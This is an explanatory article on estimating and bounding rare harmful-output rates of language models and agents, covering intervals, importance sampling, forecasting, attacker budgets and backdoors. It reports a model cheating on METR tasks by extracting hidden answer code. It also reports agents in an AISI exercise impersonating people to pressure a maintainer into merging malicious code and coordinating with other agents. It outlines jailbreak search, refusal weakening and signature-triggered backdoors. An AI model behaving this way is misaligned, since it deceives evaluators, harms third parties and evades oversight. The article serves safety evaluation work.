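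The tester also has to decide when to stop. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the confidence limits jump whenever a harmful answer appears. If the tester watches the bound and stops when it looks favorable, the bound no longer holds with the stated confidence, so it is safer to fix the number of answers in advance.

To bound the failure probability of one particularly important prompt below 1%, a tester needs 300 clean answers to it. For an average over many prompts, new prompts are usually a better use of the budget. With n independent prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

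(B + W/K)/n,

where B is the variance between prompts and W is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Going from one answer per prompt to two cuts the variance by a third, and even unlimited answers would cut it only by two-thirds. Doubling the number of prompts halves it.

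Tests differ in how much results vary between questions and between repeated answers to the same question. *New Report* (2026), from NIST, the American standards agency, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models scored about 83% on average. On questions about tables, the models answered the same question more consistently, but their results varied more between questions. The reverse was true for questions about logical fallacies, so repeated answers are more useful there.

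Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to remove the randomness, unless the tester wants to study the model at the new setting. For example, if a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and one across a set of true-or-false questions, its average score is 67% with ordinary sampling. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, and the score rises to 75%. Similarly, a model that gives a harmful answer once in a hundred times might never do so at temperature zero, but users with the ordinary setting would still see such answers.

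### Errors by the judge

When there are too many answers for people to grade, another program has to grade them, and it will miss some failures. If it catches only a share s of them, the bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(sn), as with any imperfect oracle. If the program finds no failures in 10,000 answers and s = 0.8, the bound is 3.75 in 10,000 instead of 3.

The tester can estimate s by giving the judge known failures. If the judge catches all of 100, s is at least 97%, at 95% confidence. But somebody has already recognised these failures, and the judge may do worse on subtler ones.

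*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak judge with a stronger one. Four language models each translated 151 descriptions of engineering systems into SysMLv2, a formal modelling language, giving 604 cases. The stronger judge, a commercial checker, rejected 295 of the first drafts. The weak judge, a simpler program that checked only the grammar, caught 235 of these, so its s was about 0.80, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.84.

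LaVoie and colleagues then sent the commercial checker's error messages back to the model and let it try again. All 604 cases passed after at most seven repairs. With no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.495%, which they claim only for prompts of this kind and this mixture of four models.

Even that claim is somewhat too strong, because the four models received the same 151 descriptions, and a description that is difficult for one is probably difficult for the others. Counting descriptions instead of cases raises the bound to 2.0%, which is also the bound for each model on its own.

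The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Each run ended only when the checker found no errors, so the 604 successes mean only that the repair process finished every time. The researchers did not test whether the finished models describe the right systems. Two cases needed more than four repairs. With a limit of four, they would have counted as failures, and the bound for 604 independent cases would have been about 1.0%.

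### How to count cheating

A change in the scoring rule can affect a result far more than chance does. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules.

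| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. The interval for that rule accounts for chance but not for the choice of rule, and the other two estimates lie outside it. The middle interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks.

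METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, and it thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The same problem arises when a tester counts failures to estimate a failure probability instead of a time horizon. The tester has to decide whether an answer that passes the test by a forbidden method counts as a success or a failure, because the binomial formula doesn't determine this.

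### New versions and new instructions

A bound applies to the whole system that produced the answers, not just to the model. This includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before the user's message. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's tests and safety, Anthropic reported that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions on the claude.ai website than when programmers accessed it directly without a system prompt. A bound calculated from answers on the website could therefore be too low for direct access.

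A change to ordinary software may affect only a few inputs, which limits how much it can raise p. This limit rarely applies to a language model, because one new sentence in the system prompt enters the calculation of every answer. New tools raise a similar problem. A model that can search the web receives text that was not in the earlier tests, and the model may have new ways to do harm.

The safe course is to test each version again, but the chance of a wrong bound grows with each test. If a developer releases twelve versions a year and each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low is 46%. Testing each version at 99.6% confidence reduces this to about 5%, but takes 1.8 times as many answers.

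The International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) advises actuaries to keep testing and monitoring a system after its release, including when developers retrain it. It also says that test data should represent the people and situations the system will meet. For a chatbot, these keep changing as people find new uses for it and change how they write to it.

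### Unsanctioned actions in 122 agent runs

Agents, models that use tools and work through a task in many steps, are harder to test in large numbers because one run can take a long time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models on a simulated hacking exercise 122 times in all. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in ten of these runs, during July 2026, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent created false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

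Ten out of 122 is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. AISI's figures also allow a breakdown by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10% to 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 4% to 15% |

The overall rate depends on the mix of models. If AISI had run only Mythos 5, it would probably have seen a rate more than twice as high.

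The intervals are also too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the unsanctioned actions came from this one line of activity, so the nine Mythos 5 runs may provide only as much information as a few independent runs.

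None of these rates applies to ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable by the intended route. The runs prove that the behaviour is possible, but AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely it is in other conditions.

### When the usual error bars fail

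Miller's 2024 paper recommends that evaluators report a standard error and the number of questions with every score. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate and n is the number of questions. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of r. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution.

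The approximation is poor when the sample is small or the rate is close to 0 or 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples gave worse results. The table compares the usual interval with the Clopper-Pearson interval and the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend.

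| Failures in 100 answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 4.9% to 17.6% |

Bowyer and colleagues advise against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred questions. When failures are rare, a large sample isn't enough either, because the approximation's accuracy depends more on the number of failures than on the number of answers. With one to three failures, the lower end of the normal interval is below zero even after a million answers. The bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, doesn't help when there are no failures, because every new sample has none either.

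Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to Clopper-Pearson, which is often wider than necessary. That is reasonable for comparing models on a benchmark, but for a safety claim, Clopper-Pearson's guaranteed coverage is worth the extra width. For groups of related questions, they recommend a Bayesian method that models the groups directly, since even Miller's corrected standard errors did badly in small samples.

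NIST adds that evaluators should say what they want to estimate, such as accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark or accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The interval for the wider range is larger because the benchmark is only a sample of it. A claim about future use requires the estimate for the wider range, and even that is relevant only if users ask similar questions.

Some of this advice is now part of publication practice. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reproduces an author checklist with instructions to explain what error bars cover and how they were calculated, and a warning against symmetric bars that imply negative error rates. NIST is preparing broader guidance and, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments on a draft until the end of March 2026.

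### Error margins in system cards

Developers follow this advice unevenly in their reports. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported that 98.76% of responses to harmful requests were harmless, plus or minus 0.29%. If that margin is a 95% interval, it corresponds to about 5,600 independent answers. If it is one standard error, it corresponds to about 1,500, so readers need to know which it is.

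The card also gives separate results for the model's two modes, 98.45% ± 0.46% with standard thinking and 99.06% ± 0.36% with extended thinking. Combining the two margins as if they were independent gives the overall margin of 0.29%. If both modes answered the same prompts, their failures are probably correlated, and the overall margin could be as large as 0.41%.

More recent documents also vary in whether they report margins of error. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described a slight drop in one accuracy score as within error bars. The same month, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement gave no margin beside either figure. If the tests used 200 independent requests, the interval for Astra would be about 87% to 95%, and if they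 used 10,000, it would be 91% to 92%. The improvement is too large to be chance in either case, but the width of the interval matters to anyone who wants to know how many requests get through.

These percentages come from collections of harmful requests, so they don't bound p in everyday use. Converting them requires knowing how common such requests are. If they made up one use in 1,000 and resembled Anthropic's test prompts, a model with Opus 4.1's rate would give about 12,400 harmful responses in a billion uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't treat a clean result as a general guarantee either. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI clarified that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

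## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

A tester who grades 10,000 answers has a 1% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million uses. A model used a billion times a day would fail this way about 1,000 times a day. To estimate how often such failures occur, researchers either make them more common during the test and correct for this afterwards, or measure how close the model comes to failing and extrapolate.

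A failure rate of one in a million can mean that one prompt in a million always gets a bad answer, or that every prompt gets a bad answer once in a million tries. In the first case, repeating other prompts reveals nothing, but anyone who finds the bad prompt can reproduce the failure at will. In the second, a tester can study the failure with any prompt, and a user would need about 700,000 tries for an even chance of seeing it. Real models have both kinds of rarity, and most methods deal with only one.

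### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each result to correct for the change in distribution. Suppose one in 10,000 prompts in real use mixes two languages, and a model fails on 2% of these prompts and on no others. The failure probability is then two in a million, and a test of 1,000 prompts drawn from real use would almost certainly show no failures.

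The tester instead makes half of the 1,000 prompts mixed-language ones. They are now 5,000 times as common as in real use, so each counts for only 1/5,000. About 10 of the 500 fail, and the estimate is

10 × (1/5,000) / 1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁶,

which is correct. In general the estimate is

(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) × D(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where f(x) is 1 if input x causes a failure and 0 otherwise, D(x) is the probability of x in real use, and Q(x) is its probability in the test.

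This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals p, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the model also fails on one ordinary prompt in 100,000, which raises p to about 12 in a million. The test includes only 500 ordinary prompts, so it has a 99.5% chance of missing these failures, which leaves the estimate near two in a million, about six times too low. In the remaining 0.5% of cases, the test finds one ordinary failure with a weight of about 2, and the estimate is more than 150 times too high. Importance sampling therefore works well only if the tester already has a fair idea of where the failures are.

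### Rare prompts in small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version of the problem in which they could check the answers. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random texts from eight precisely defined distributions, and each model always output its most likely next token. A "failure" occurred when that token matched a chosen target from a vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens.

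The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured these by running 2³², or 4.3 billion, random inputs, but limited each estimation method to 2¹⁶, or 65,536, runs. In that many runs of ordinary sampling, the most common targets each have about an even chance of appearing at least once, and the rarest have a chance of about one in 15,000.

Two of the methods compared use importance sampling and search for texts that lead to the target token. The others extrapolate from the distribution of activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. One of these, QLD, splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns n activations into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 inputs would provide as many combinations as the full measurement had samples.

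Importance sampling did best overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. On the four-layer model, the losses that Wu and Hilton report imply that the best method was typically off by a factor of about 5. Guessing the same probability for every token would be off by a factor of about 14, so the methods improved on a constant guess, but only modestly.

Even this figure overstates the methods' accuracy. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no text that produced the target, so the estimate was zero. To handle these zeros, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester of a real model wouldn't have. The true values were also uncertain at the low end, since a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

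An estimate doesn't have to depend on finding a failure, though. Wu and Hilton mention SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen result, but if the bits behave like coin tosses, the probability of that result is 2⁻²⁵⁶. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argued for much the same reason that methods that examine the inside of a model are more promising than those that only run it. But in the experiments so far, searching for failures has worked better.

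### Splitting and scoring

Another way to estimate the probability of a rare failure is to approach it in stages. Adaptive multilevel splitting starts with, say, 1,000 random points and scores each by how close it is to failure. The tester replaces the lower-scoring half with copies of the survivors, then moves the points at random, rejecting any move that would take a point below the new minimum score. Each round narrows the search to a region half as probable as the last, so if failures become common after 30 rounds, the probability of failure is about 2⁻³⁰, or one in a billion.

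In the ideal case, 1,000 points and 30 rounds give an error of about 17%. Ordinary sampling would need about 33 billion inputs to match that.

Small random moves are difficult with text because changing one word can have a large effect. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore apply splitting to the activations just before the model chooses its token. The score is the margin by which the target token leads or trails its strongest competitor. But the points now come from a distribution fitted to the activations of real inputs, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the fit. Parulekar and Liu use a distribution that makes extreme values fairly common. With a normal distribution instead, the typical loss in their tuning runs was about five times higher.

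They tested the method on the same models and distributions that Wu and Hilton used, and found that the best method depends on how the errors are scored. The table shows three scoring rules for a token whose true probability is one in a billion. Only the last rule, which is their own, gives a finite penalty to an estimate of zero.

| Estimate | Squared error in powers of ten | Itakura-Saito loss, used by Wu and Hilton | Parulekar and Liu's loss, symmetric setting |
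|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Ten times too low | 1 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Zero | Infinite | Infinite | 30 |

When their loss penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, splitting was the best method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal to QLD on the two-layer one. With heavier penalties for underestimates, QLD did best because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average but more erratic. Some of its estimates were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to cases where the fitted distribution had the wrong tail.

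Penalizing low estimates more heavily makes sense for a safety claim. But a method that usually overestimates doesn't provide an upper confidence bound. QLD has no stated limit on how often it underestimates, and there is no theorem that its bias will be in the same direction in a larger model.

### Forecasts from the highest probabilities

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with full-size commercial models and extracted more information from each prompt. A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time. The probability that the model fails on a given prompt is what they call the elicitation probability. Two prompts that both get harmless answers may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a trillion, and knowing this difference helps a good deal in estimating how the model might respond to other prompts.

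The method extrapolates from how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. Suppose about one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and about one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 then multiplies the exponent by three quarters, from −8 to −6. If this pattern continues, the forecasts are as follows.

| Prompts | Highest elicitation probability expected |
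|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1,000 |

In symbols, if Q(n) is the level that one prompt in n exceeds, then −ln(−ln Q(n)) rises in a straight line with ln n. This expectation comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of distributions take one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set.

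With only ten points, the forecast can vary a lot by chance. If the second measured value in the example were 3 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁶, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about nine times lower.

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models and their base models, which had not had safety training. Sampling enough answers to measure tiny probabilities would have taken too much computation, so they used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate exactly in a single pass through the model. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

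The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of more than 3,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method that fitted one curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time.

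Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of many prompts produces the sentence,

1 − Π (1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt i. This can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. For up to 500,000 prompts, forecasts from 1,000 were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Checking for a specific sentence is a narrow test of harmful help, since the model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

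The forecasts were more accurate for multiple-choice questions, where the failure is choosing the option that gives the model more power or keeps it running. The rare input was a system prompt, which could be any one of 100,000. Forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.06 orders of magnitude. When no system prompt in the test set made the model prefer the bad option, forecasts of how many would do so were off by a factor of about 11.

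These results are useful for deciding which model or kind of request needs more attention, but they are too imprecise to replace a confidence bound. Jones and colleagues also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, and warn that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Language models sometimes give harmful answers to prompts that they nearly always refuse. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available models 313 harmful questions, without any tricks to get around the models' training. For each question, they first generated an answer by choosing the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers.

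| Model | Questions with a harmful most-likely answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second. For some questions, a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

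Another model judged the answers, and with this many samples its false alarms matter. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the questions, even if the tested model never failed. False alarms can't explain most of the table, though. If they were equally common for all models and questions, Olmo's 17.9% would limit them to about one in 50,000 answers, and they would account for at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points.

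Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, sample answers from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version they sampled from. If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few answers with enormous weights will dominate the estimate. To prevent this, they mix the two models or switch back to the original after the first few tokens, and choose the settings using a tenth of the questions.

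With 500 to 1,000 samples, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Using 10 to 20 times fewer samples makes it practical to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But the comparison left out every question for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harmful answer, so it supports the method down to about one in 10,000 but could not test smaller estimates.

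Angell and colleagues had a model reword each question 25 times without changing its meaning, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several powers of ten. For one question to Phi-4, it rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ in the worst rewording. The lower figure is too small to verify by sampling, but the higher one is easy to check, and samples for the riskiest rewordings did contain harmful answers. A low estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other people word the same request differently.

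Angell and colleagues then used such estimates to predict the worst probability among new prompts, with good results. Their test was easier than Jones and colleagues' test because the new prompts outnumbered the old ones by only about two to one, and a random split would put rewordings of the same question in both groups.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also start from a less safe version of the model, but they extrapolate instead of weighting. They blend it with the original model in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. If the rate is 10% when half of the blend is the original model, 1% at 60% and 0.1% at 70%, extending the straight line through these points on a logarithmic scale gives a rate of one in a million for the original model alone.

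Pernice and Aranguri tried this on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with requests that it had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify those it would accept at least once in 100,000 tries. The method matched ordinary sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers. This shows that the method ranks requests well, but not that its probabilities are accurate. They say that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

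### Adding up harmful branches

All of these estimates can be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues have a method whose result can't be too high, as long as the judge is right.

It treats all possible answers to one prompt as a tree. Each possible first token is a branch from the root, each possible second token is a branch from the first, and so on. The model supplies the exact probability of every branch, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the probabilities along the path. If three tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01 lead to text that the judge classifies as harmful, the model will produce that text with probability 10⁻⁵. Nazeri and colleagues count every answer that begins with that text as harmful, so they can add the whole 10⁻⁵ to the total and stop exploring the branch. If they then find a separate harmful branch with probability 3 × 10⁻⁶,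 the total rises to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

Adding branches can only raise the total, so the total is always a lower bound on the true probability. The search uses signals from inside the model to decide which branches to explore first. If these signals are poor guides, the bound will be low and not very informative, but it will still be correct. The bound needs no confidence level because it doesn't depend on chance.

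The table compares this lower bound with the upper end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from ordinary sampling. Each method generated about 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0, always drawing from the ten most likely tokens.

| Model | Subject of the prompt | Lower bound from the tree | Upper bound from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | A dangerous substance | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | A dangerous substance | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
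| Llama 3.2 3B | Breaking into a network | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Robbing a bank | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10.2% |

The upper bounds are so high because 1,000 tokens make only a few answers. The 26% bound corresponds to about 12 answers without a failure. More sampling would reduce it, but getting it close to the lower bound for Phi-4 would take more than 10¹⁴ answers without a failure.

A lower bound shouldn't be read as an estimate. For the bank prompt, the bound was about 70 times higher at a temperature of 0.4 than at 1.0. This doesn't show that the model is safer at 1.0, since the search may have found a smaller share of the failures there. Each bound holds only for the temperature and choice of tokens used.

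In the first three experiments in the table, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any word from a short list of forbidden words. One of the words is the name of a networking package with many lawful uses, and an answer that mentioned it while warning against misuse would still count as harmful. In these cases, Nazeri and colleagues prove that the model can produce a listed word with at least the stated probability. Readers have to judge separately whether such an answer would do any harm.

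### Why a safety claim needs an upper bound

If the judge is right, a lower bound above zero proves that the model violates its specification. The bound of 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama 3.2 3B means that a billion repetitions of that prompt at those settings would produce at least 430 flagged answers on average. A developer who considers that too many can reject the model without further tests.

A lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer can't justify approving a model. A lower bound of 10⁻¹⁴ is compatible with a true probability of 10⁻¹³ or of 1%. To claim that a model is safe enough, the developer has to put an upper bound on the combined probability of all the harmful answers that the search did not find.

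The tree could in principle provide this limit too. The probabilities of all the answers add up to 1, so if a search finds harmless complete answers with a total probability of h, the probability p of a harmful one is at most 1 − h. This works perfectly for a yes-or-no question with a one-token answer, because the model's probabilities give p directly, but it quickly becomes infeasible as answers get longer. If a model has two equally likely choices at each of 100 tokens, there are about 10³⁰ answers. To show that p is below one in a million, the search would have to list and judge 99.9999% of them.

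Importance sampling and splitting don't close this gap either, because they only give estimates. An estimate can have an error margin, but a margin calculated from the observed results doesn't account for a group of failures that the test never reached. In the earlier example, the tester who missed the ordinary failures would see about 10 failures with equal weights and calculate a margin that looks reasonable.

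### What extrapolation assumes about the tail

A forecast assumes that the unobserved part of the distribution follows the same pattern as the observed part. A rare kind of prompt can break this assumption. For the forecasts in the table above, suppose that one prompt in 100,000 contains an odd phrase that always makes the model comply. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including such a prompt, so the fitted line will almost certainly look the same as before. It will predict that the highest probability of compliance among a million prompts is about 0.3%, but about ten of those prompts will make the model comply every time.

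Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its answers to today's prompts may show no trend that hints at the change.

Extrapolating a tail worked in one case from computer arithmetic. When Lefèvre and colleagues searched for the sines that are hardest to round, they found almost exactly as many hard cases as they would expect if the digits were random coin tosses. By the same reasoning, the hardest case should have had about 63 identical digits in a row, but it had 68, which had only about a 3% chance. So even when the pattern holds, the worst case can be well beyond the forecast. Lefèvre and colleagues could base their accuracy requirement on the real worst case because they had searched every input.

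The Pentium's division error is closer to the example of the odd phrase. Ordinary quotients were correctly rounded and did not get gradually worse near the missing table entries. A tester could have measured the rounding errors of a billion correct divisions without finding any trend that pointed to the fault. A test aimed at the boundaries in the table would have helped. For language models, researchers know a few ways to aim tests, such as weakening a model's tendency to refuse, but they have no list of fault classes like the one for arithmetic.

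## Attackers, hidden triggers and models that recognise tests

A bound on p applies to future use only if future use resembles the test. For AI models, this assumption fails more seriously than any other. Users keep finding new things to ask, attackers look for prompts that make the model fail, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

### When use differs from the test

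If the difference is small, we can still limit the damage. Let Q(x) be the probability of input x in the test and D(x) its probability in use. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

d = ½ Σ |D(x) − Q(x)|.

This is also the largest difference between the probabilities that any one set of inputs has in the test and in use. The failing inputs are one such set, so if their probability is p in the test, it is at most

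p + d

in use.

Suppose a chatbot for nurses answers 30,000 test prompts without a failure, which puts p below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. About 2% of the test prompts ask about drug doses, compared with 10% of the prompts in use. If nothing else changes, d is 0.08, and the failure probability in use could be as high as 8.01%.

That is much too pessimistic here, because the test included about 600 dose questions and the chatbot answered them all correctly. A second formula takes this into account. If no input is more than w times as frequent in use as in the test, the failure probability in use is at most

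w × p.

Dose questions are five times as frequent in use, so w is 5 and the limit is 5 in 10,000.

The second formula gives no useful limit when users send something that could not have occurred in the test, because w is then infinite. The tester can count such inputs separately and assume that the model fails on all of them. If they make up a share ε of use, the limit becomes wp + ε. For example, if 1% of the nurses' messages contain photographs and the test had none, the limit is 1.05%. Almost all of that limit comes from the photographs, so more tests without photographs would hardly lower it.

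Measuring d or w for text is hard because almost every long prompt occurs only once. But any classifier that separates test prompts from real ones gives a lower limit on d. If it labels 60% of test prompts and 10% of real prompts as tests, d is at least 0.5.

### Attackers who search for failures

Someone who knows a prompt that always makes the model fail can send it every time. This makes d almost 1 and w at least 1/p, so both formulas allow a failure probability of 1.

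In a 2024 discussion of Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with Tegmark, accepted that tests can give real probabilistic bounds when nobody is attacking the system and the inputs in use are distributed like those in the tests. But attackers look for the odd cases that nobody tested, however often the system is right otherwise. Such attacks used to require rare skills, which Omohundro expected AI to make widely available. He concluded that testing would remain useful during development but would no longer be adequate for systems deployed among powerful AIs.

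A chip designer in the same discussion expected AI capabilities to advance faster than formal verification. Chip companies still rely on simulation for large designs, even after thousands of engineer-years of work on proofs. He therefore thought developers of advanced AI would have to rely on directed and random testing, made as broad as possible.

Omohundro is right about what a statistical bound means to an attacker. The table below shows how many tries an attacker needs to find a failure that occurs once in a billion ordinary uses.

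| What the attacker does | Chance of success per try | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sends ordinary prompts | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| Searches a class with 1 in 1,000 prompts and all the failures | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| Gets closer in nine steps, and can tell when each step works | 1 in 10 per step | about 140 |
| Repeats a prompt that always fails | 1 | 1 |

The third row assumes that the attacker gets useful feedback, which a model may not provide. Even without feedback, 10,000 people who each send a million ordinary prompts would almost certainly find the failure, and only one of them has to publish it. Tim Coe's search among the Pentium's worst divisors resembled the case in the second row.

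However, testers can search too, so the chip designer's proposal is stronger if the directed tests include serious attacks.

### Bounds for a stated attack budget

Testers can still calculate a bound if they specify what the attacker can do. The simplest way is to count whole attacks instead of prompts. Suppose a developer hires 300 attackers, drawn at random from a defined group, and allows each of them 10,000 tries. If they work independently and none succeeds, the developer can be 95% confident that another attacker from the same group, given the same number of tries, has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. If 1,000 such attackers arrive after release, the expected number of successes could still be as high as 10.

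The second formula gives another bound. If an attacker has B tries, and in each try no input is more than w times as likely as in the test, the chance of at least one failure is at most

B × w × p.

With 10,000 tries, a w of 1,000 and a p of one in a billion, this comes to 1%. The figure holds even if the attacker learns from earlier tries, as long as w stays within the limit. But developers can rarely enforce that limit on people who write their own prompts.

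Developers need a new test if attackers can make more tries than the original test allowed. An attacker with 100,000 tries could repeat the tested attack ten times, which would raise the 1% limit to about 10%, but might also use the early tries to improve the later ones. Developers can limit how many requests an account sends, though attackers can open more accounts. If the developer has released the model's parameters, attackers can run the model on their own computers as often as they like.

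New versions of a model also need to be tested with new attacks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) got worse and that the company changed which high-risk requests the models refuse.

### Undetectable backdoors

The person who trains a model can plant a backdoor in it, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's output when the input contains a trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays another company to train a program for approving loans. The bank tests the program on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company can change a few digits of any application so that the program approves it, and can sell this service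 to applicants.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors are impossible to find in practice. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public key. The company adds a check to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor is activated. Otherwise the model gives its usual answer.

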